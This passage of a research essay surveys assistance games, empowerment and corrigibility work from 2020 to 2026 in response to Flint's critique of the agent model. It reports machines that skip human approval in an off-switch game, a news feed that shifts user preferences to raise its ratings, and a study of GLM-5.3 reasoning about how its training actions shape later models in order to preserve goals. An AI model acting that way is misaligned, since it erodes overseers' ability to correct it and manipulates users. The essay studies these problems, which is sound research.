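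The plans come closest to Flint's post on embedded agency. Russell writes that a full theory of provably beneficial AI, with meaningful formal guarantees, "needs a better theory of embedded agency". He draws on MIRI's work and on earlier work by Orseau and Ring, and says CHAI hopes to collaborate with MIRI. Real machines are part of their environment, so they could interfere with their own sensors to create illusory rewards. They could also make their own internals easier for people to read, and so win more trust. Flint worried about the paradoxes of self-prediction, but Russell's examples are more concrete, and at least the first is plainly a way for things to go wrong.

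The report also names the "plasticity" of human preferences as a topic. "Version 0" of CHAI's model assumes that preferences are stable, and Russell warns that this could lead to machines that "freely modify human preferences". He does not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. A machine that assumes preferences never change cannot detect that it has changed one, so it does not treat doing so as harmful. If a music service plays one band for a month and the listener then starts asking for it, the machine will conclude that the listener liked the band all along. Flint and Shah had discussed a case with the same mistaken assumption, in which a person changes and the machine fails to notice, but here the machine causes the change.

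Russell also hopes to improve on noisy rationality, because it doesn't account for people being more accurate when decisions are easy. In that model, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much better one option is than the other, so someone choosing between a $50 note and nothing would be as likely to make a mistake as someone comparing two complicated phone contracts, one of which is $50 cheaper overall.

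So CHAI shared Flint's concerns about misspecification, embedded machines and changing people, but its plans leave out the possibility that a person has no single set of preferences even at one moment. CHAI treats people as having preferences, and plans to study how these produce behaviour, how they change and how to combine those of different people. Even the report's work on humans who are uncertain about their own preferences assumes that those preferences are definite. The plans also don't cover assisting a rainforest, which is unsurprising because CHAI's principles concern human preferences.

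### Flint's essays of April 2021

Flint returned to the subject in two essays in late April 2021. The shorter one, "Beware over-use of the agent model", argues that the danger comes less from any particular fault in the model than from having only one model. People who always look through the same lens cannot tell which features belong to the world and which to the lens. Flint later compared this to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that one forgets the two differ. People who think they are agents deep down will expect any intelligent machine to be one too, and will build machines that really are agents. Flint asks for a good second lens but does not offer one. One reader agreed with Flint but struggled to say what anyone should do about it.

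In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Flint (2021) is more specific and focuses on what he calls the fixed-policy assumption. A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. In the agent model, the policy stays fixed while the environment changes over time.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, because it looks for one value function, or measure of how good things are, that explains a series of choices. Suppose someone chooses between sweet and healthy food ten times. If their preference is fixed, it is either for sweet food or for healthy food, and each choice is evidence about which. If it can change freely before every choice, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible histories of preference. One of these will match the ten choices perfectly, whatever they were, but it won't help predict the eleventh.

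This shows only that preferences cannot change without limit. In a footnote, Flint suggests that the method might work if something limited how fast the value function could change. The repaired meal planner has such a limit. Flint also praises work by Orseau, McGill and Legg, who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer which goal something was pursuing and when. Their method lets the goal switch, so the problem is less hopeless than the essay's main text suggests.

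A fixed policy can also be flexible. "Order whatever the person chose last time" is a fixed rule, but the orders change when the person's choices do. Similarly, the robot in CIRL can follow one policy throughout while its beliefs and behaviour change. Flint allows for policies that behave differently at different times. He also considers letting actions and observations modify the policy itself, but objects that if every part of it can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold.

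The essay describes twelve pitfalls of the agent model. Four concern how people see themselves and each other, and eight involve machines. The best known is the "agency hand-off fallacy". Designers who believe that a powerful AI must contain an unchanging decision algorithm will build one that does, and they then have to hand over influence over the future when they build it. They seem to have to either solve a wide array of philosophical and technical problems beforehand or deploy a system that may do things they would not approve of. Flint thinks this is a false choice, because other designs are possible.

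That is a fair criticism of the standard model, but it applies less well to CHAI's approach, where information about preferences keeps arriving. A changing algorithm also does not guarantee that people stay in charge, because a system could keep rewriting itself and still reach a point where nobody can stop it or control what it becomes. Flint does not describe any of the alternative designs, so it is hard to judge whether they would avoid this.

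Another pitfall is "looking for fixed values". A machine that infers a single value function from someone's behaviour may wrongly treat those values as permanent. Flint gives the examples of children, whose ways of making decisions change greatly as they grow up, and adults going through major life changes. Like the original meal planner, the machine may then get their values wrong and take undesirable actions.

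Flint also worries about corrigibility, which here means that people can modify an AI after deploying it. A machine that models itself as an agent assumes its decision algorithm cannot be changed, so it may find an engineer's attempts to alter that algorithm bizarre or incomprehensible. The off-switch game does not cover this case, because the human in that game can stop the robot but cannot rewrite it. Flint does not say what the machine would do then; it might resist the engineer or do nothing.

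These pitfalls only partly meet Shah's request to hear exactly how a misspecified system would misbehave. For each one, Flint explains what the machine would believe, what is actually true and which assumption caused the error. This improves on his 2020 post, where he predicted only that such systems were likely to misbehave. But he usually stops at the false belief, without saying how the machine would act on it. He goes furthest on fixed values, where he identifies a type of machine, the people it would misunderstand and the mistake it would make, although "undesirable actions" is still vague. Shah had already conceded that case.

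Shah had doubted that the criticism applied to intelligent systems in general, rather than to particular designs, and the essay does little to remove that doubt. In all five pitfalls about how machines model themselves or others, someone has programmed the AI to use the agent model. Flint points out that engineers can use the agent model to design a system that does not use it internally, such as a robot vacuum that has no concept of itself as an agent.

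Shah summarised the essay in two paragraphs for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, using the hand-off as the only example. Flint had approved a draft of the summary in the comments. Shah added no opinion, so the summary does not show whether the essay had answered the request.

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter, was more interested in the pitfalls that concern people. Worley found it ironic that thinking of oneself as an agent could reduce one's agency, meaning the ability to choose what to do. Worley wrote that people who hate themselves put their effort into the hatred instead of into changing, and called procrastination "basically the textbook example of a failure of agency". Worley suggested that people might eventually hold the agent model only loosely, or do without it. Flint agreed, and called the model a great lens to pick up when it helps and put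 down by choice.

Flint wanted researchers to look for a "post-agent model" for AI instead of adapting the agent model to embedded machines. He thought research on how thinking depends on the body might help, and named the roboticist Rodney Brooks's work on "intelligence without representation" as a subject for a later post. He did not propose optimizing systems, which he had defined ten months earlier, as the replacement.

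## 2020 to 2026: how later research treated the agent assumption

In the same month as Flint's post, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that a machine could help someone by increasing their ability to affect their surroundings, without inferring their goals. The work came from people close to CHAI, including Anca Dragan, who had also co-written the CIRL paper.

### Helping without inferring a goal

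The method uses empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. The empowerment of a state *s* is

E(*s*) = max I(actions; final state | *s*),

where I is mutual information, or how much knowing the actions tells you about the final state, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a certain outcome, this is just the logarithm of the number of different end states the person can reach. Someone who can get to eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone locked in one room has none.

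Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but opening A and D as well doesn't raise it further. A robot that tries to guess the person's goal might open only B when the person wants to go through C.

They tested the idea in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trap a person who is trying to reach a goal. The robot can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. In the harder version, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. Each method had 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

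| Robot's method | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, treating every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Already knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The failures happen when the robot puts a block on the true goal. The person walks up to the block and waits, which gives the robot no new information, so both stay stuck. Shah had wanted this kind of answer when asking Flint exactly how a misspecified system would misbehave. But the robot did just as badly when its list of candidates included every space on the grid, so misspecification is not the only cause. The empowerment robot avoids this failure because a person with a block beside them has fewer places to go. But it is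 slower, and inferring the goal works better when the list of goals is short and correct.

Calculating empowerment took too long for experiments with real people, so Du and colleagues roughly approximated it by simulating random futures and measuring how widely the end states varied. They tried this in a game in which players land a spacecraft. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and players landed successfully more often.

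*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), from Berkeley and Princeton, has the machine measure effective empowerment, which is how much a person's actual choices affect the future. The 2020 definition counted everything a person could do, including things they never would. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time, summed over the whole interaction, with later moments counting for less. A neural network learns to estimate it from experience, which lets the method work in larger settings such as Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

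A drawback of the new definition is that it ignores options people never use. Someone who turns left or right at a junction equally often, reaching a different room each way, has 1 bit of effective empowerment there, but someone who always turns left has none, whether the corridor on the right is open or bricked up. A machine that maximises this measure has little reason to keep a fire exit clear if nobody has ever used it.

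The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people obtain. The method does not require people to have a reward function, but the proof assumes that they follow one with noisy rationality and that every possible reward function of a certain form is equally likely.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, describes a version for language models, an assistant that completes code for programmers. Shallow Review lists the paper in *Assistance games, assistive agents*, its overview of this research area. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of code is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Typing boilerplate gives programmers almost no influence over the result, so they lose little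 by handing it over. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

Flint questioned both whether people have objectives and whether they are decision-makers separate from an environment. Empowerment doesn't require objectives, but it still assumes the separation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states that its only structural assumption is that the human takes actions in an environment. This causes no problem for a programmer at a keyboard. For a rainforest, someone would first have to decide which events count as the forest's actions, and it is hard to say whether a seed sprouting is something the forest does or something that happens to it.

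Empowerment also does not settle how to help people with mixed feelings. A smoker who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes wants fewer options, at least until the craving passes, but a machine that only maximised options would return the cigarettes.

### Preferences that change

Shah had conceded in 2020 that a fixed reward function makes changing preferences hard to model, and Russell had warned that machines might change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and co-authors including Russell and Dragan, puts both problems into one formal model. In this model, the person's reward function is part of the state of the world, so it can change from one step to the next, and the machine's actions can influence how it changes.

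The difficulty is then deciding which reward function to use to evaluate the result. Suppose a news app can show someone a calm feed or a heated one for ten days. At first the person would rate a calm day 6 and a heated day 2. After one day of the heated feed, their tastes change, and they would rate a calm day 1 and a heated day 9. In this example, whose numbers are invented, which feed is better depends on whether it is evaluated by the person's original tastes or their changed ones.

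| Who judges | Ten calm days | Ten heated days |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are each day | 60 | 83 |
| The person as they were at the start | 60 | 20 |
| The person after the change | 10 | 90 |

A machine rewarded by a user's daily ratings will choose a heated feed, even if the user would have objected before the feed influenced them. Carroll and co-authors show that existing alignment methods can unintentionally reward this kind of influence because they assume that preferences stay the same.

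Judging everything by the person's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also stop a child who hates piano practice from becoming an adult who is glad of it. Requiring every version of the person to agree would block both the heated feed and the piano lessons. Carroll and co-authors compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious.

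This is a stronger result than anything in Flint's exchange with Shah. They had discussed a machine that fails to detect a change, which better statistics can partly fix. In the news app, even if the machine can predict exactly how the person will change, there is still no correct answer about what it should do.

Recent theory has made more progress when the machine does not cause the human's preferences to change. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human's preference can differ from round to round, and each round's reward depends on that round's preference. Their algorithms eventually earn, on average, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share. These results require the whole sequence of preferences to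 be fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter it. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as in the news app.

### Larger assistance games with a known kind of goal

Other researchers kept the assumption that the human has an objective and worked on making assistance games more practical. The largest example is AssistanceZero, a Minecraft building assistant by Laidlaw and colleagues. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead with a neural network. AlphaZero is given the rules for winning, but a building assistant is not told the goal, so Laidlaw and colleagues also trained their network to predict the human's next actions and the reward. This lets the search evaluate moves while the goal is still uncertain. The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement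 learning without planning, and in a user study it reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building.

This answers the old complaint that assistance games work only in toy problems, but it does not test Flint's objection. A building project suits the agent model unusually well because the human has a particular structure in mind and success means completing it.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues relaxed a different assumption of the original off-switch game, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their version, each may know something the other does not. In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete files on a computer. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is equally likely to suit either version. Only the human knows which version the computer runs,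 and only the assistant knows which version the code suits.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This policy has an expected value of 1. The expected value rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code. So even a machine that shares a perfectly rational human's objective will sometimes bypass the off switch. Giving the human more information does not always help, and can make the assistant defer less often.

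The off-switch result can therefore fail even when the agent model fits the human perfectly. Flint's objection was about what a human is, but a machine could get that right and still conclude that it has good reason to act without asking.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also assume that the human has one true goal, which the robot has to find among a list of candidates. Their example involves two shapes made of blocks. For the first shape, the next block has to go on the side. For the second, it can go on the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 25%, and the human then puts a block on the side. A robot that assumes the human is working as if alone reasons that this move was certain under the first shape and had a 50% chance under the second, so its new estimate is

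(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot still rates the second shape as more likely and builds it, and the human could not have made any move to stop it. A robot that expects the human to be communicating does better. It can infer that someone who wanted the second shape could have made that obvious by building upwards, so a block on the side suggests the first shape.

Here the robot becomes uncorrectable even though the true goal is on its list of possible goals and the human makes no mistakes. The remedy requires more of the human, because the robot now expects people to choose their actions partly to communicate with it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier worries that this makes a robot more sensitive to errors in its model of people, but argue that it gives people more control whether or not the model is accurate.

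### What changes when the system is a trained network

All these methods build the assistance game into the machine. But the most capable AI systems are large neural networks whose reasoning nobody designs directly, and Shah came to think this was the main difficulty for the agenda. Assistance games describe a good assistant but not how to build one, and in a later comment Shah called them "math poetry about what we want".

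Shah reasoned that training a network amounts to searching for a program that does well on the training examples. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, the resulting program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training constrains only how the program behaves on those examples, and many different programs can behave the same way on them. Two assistants might both learn to ask before deleting a file, one because it is unsure what the user wants and the other because asking earned a high score. They would behave identically until asking no longer seemed likely to earn a high score.

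Shah still regarded assistance games as a good account of what an AI system should do, and thought chatbots such as ChatGPT came close to fitting it, though probably not because of CHAI's work to any great extent. Shah considered getting a system to behave as intended the more pressing problem.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the CIRL paper, had already said something similar. In an interview for a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2021), he described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. They let researchers state assumptions precisely and find out what can go wrong, but they do not provide a method for building a safe system. He thought that just building current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems powerful enough to be dangerous.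 He also said that the real game between people and AI differs from CIRL because it involves many people, changing rewards and a lot of hidden information.

Treating assistance games as only a tool for analysis weakens one of Flint's best arguments, that CHAI uses the agent model twice, once to design machines and again inside the machines themselves. On this view, the second use disappears, and researchers can change their model whenever it stops fitting. But not everyone at CHAI used assistance games this way. Russell presented them as a new foundation for AI, and AssistanceZero contains a model of a human with a hidden goal.

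The move to trained networks has a similar effect. A language model learns about people from a large amount of writing, including novels and arguments about what people ought to want, so its designers don't have to build in the assumption that a person has a single reward function. Flint's worry about a built-in model that the machine cannot revise therefore applies less directly to the language model than to a CIRL robot. It still applies to the usual reward model in RLHF, which reduces the preferences of many raters to one number.

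### Doubt about whether there is a utility function

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a philosophical version of Flint's objection. A machine in an assistance game represents its uncertainty about a human's utility function by assigning probabilities to possible functions. Those probabilities add up to 100% even if none of the functions is correct, so the machine cannot represent the possibility that the human has no utility function.

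Spizzirri thinks there may be no true utility function, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two. If Berlin is right, some pairs of outcomes have no correct ranking, and watching people for longer will not reveal one. This problem goes further than that of changing preferences, since it would arise even for one person at one moment.

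The natural reply is to let the machine keep several scales and leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose one plan scores 8 for liberty and 3 for equality, a second scores 4 and 7, and a third scores 3 and 2. The machine can reject the third, which scores lower than the others on both values, and leave the first two unranked. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but says it only postpones the problem, because the machine still has to choose a plan. It can weigh the values against each other after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which Spizzirri thinks would not scale.

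Asking people is a better answer than Spizzirri allows. A machine that can recognise the cases without a correct ranking needs to ask only about those, and could limit its questions to the important ones. Berlin's claim creates the same difficulty for people, who also have to choose between liberty and equality without a common measure. So his view, if true, counts against a machine that treats its estimate of a utility function as final, but much less against one that helps people make such choices themselves.

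Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values, and the concepts that frame them, keep developing through interaction with people. Like Flint's search for a post-agent model, this is so far a direction for research, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can achieve it.

### A machine that reasons about its own training

Flint's third case was the machine itself. He expected it to start reasoning about its own workings and then probably to misbehave. On 15 October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

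The report supports part of Flint's prediction, since GLM-5.3 sometimes takes into account that its own actions can change what later models are like.

This danger differs from the one in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent goes wrong because reasoning about its own choice leads it to a false belief about the alternative. The reasoning that Apollo reports requires only the observation that what a model does during training affects the models that come out of it. In 2021 Flint had also suggested that a machine built on the agent model might find attempts to modify it incomprehensible, but GLM-5.3 seems to understand training well enough to try, at times, to influence its outcome. In a model with bad goals, that understanding would be more worrying than confusion, because a confused machine is unlikely to resist skilfully.
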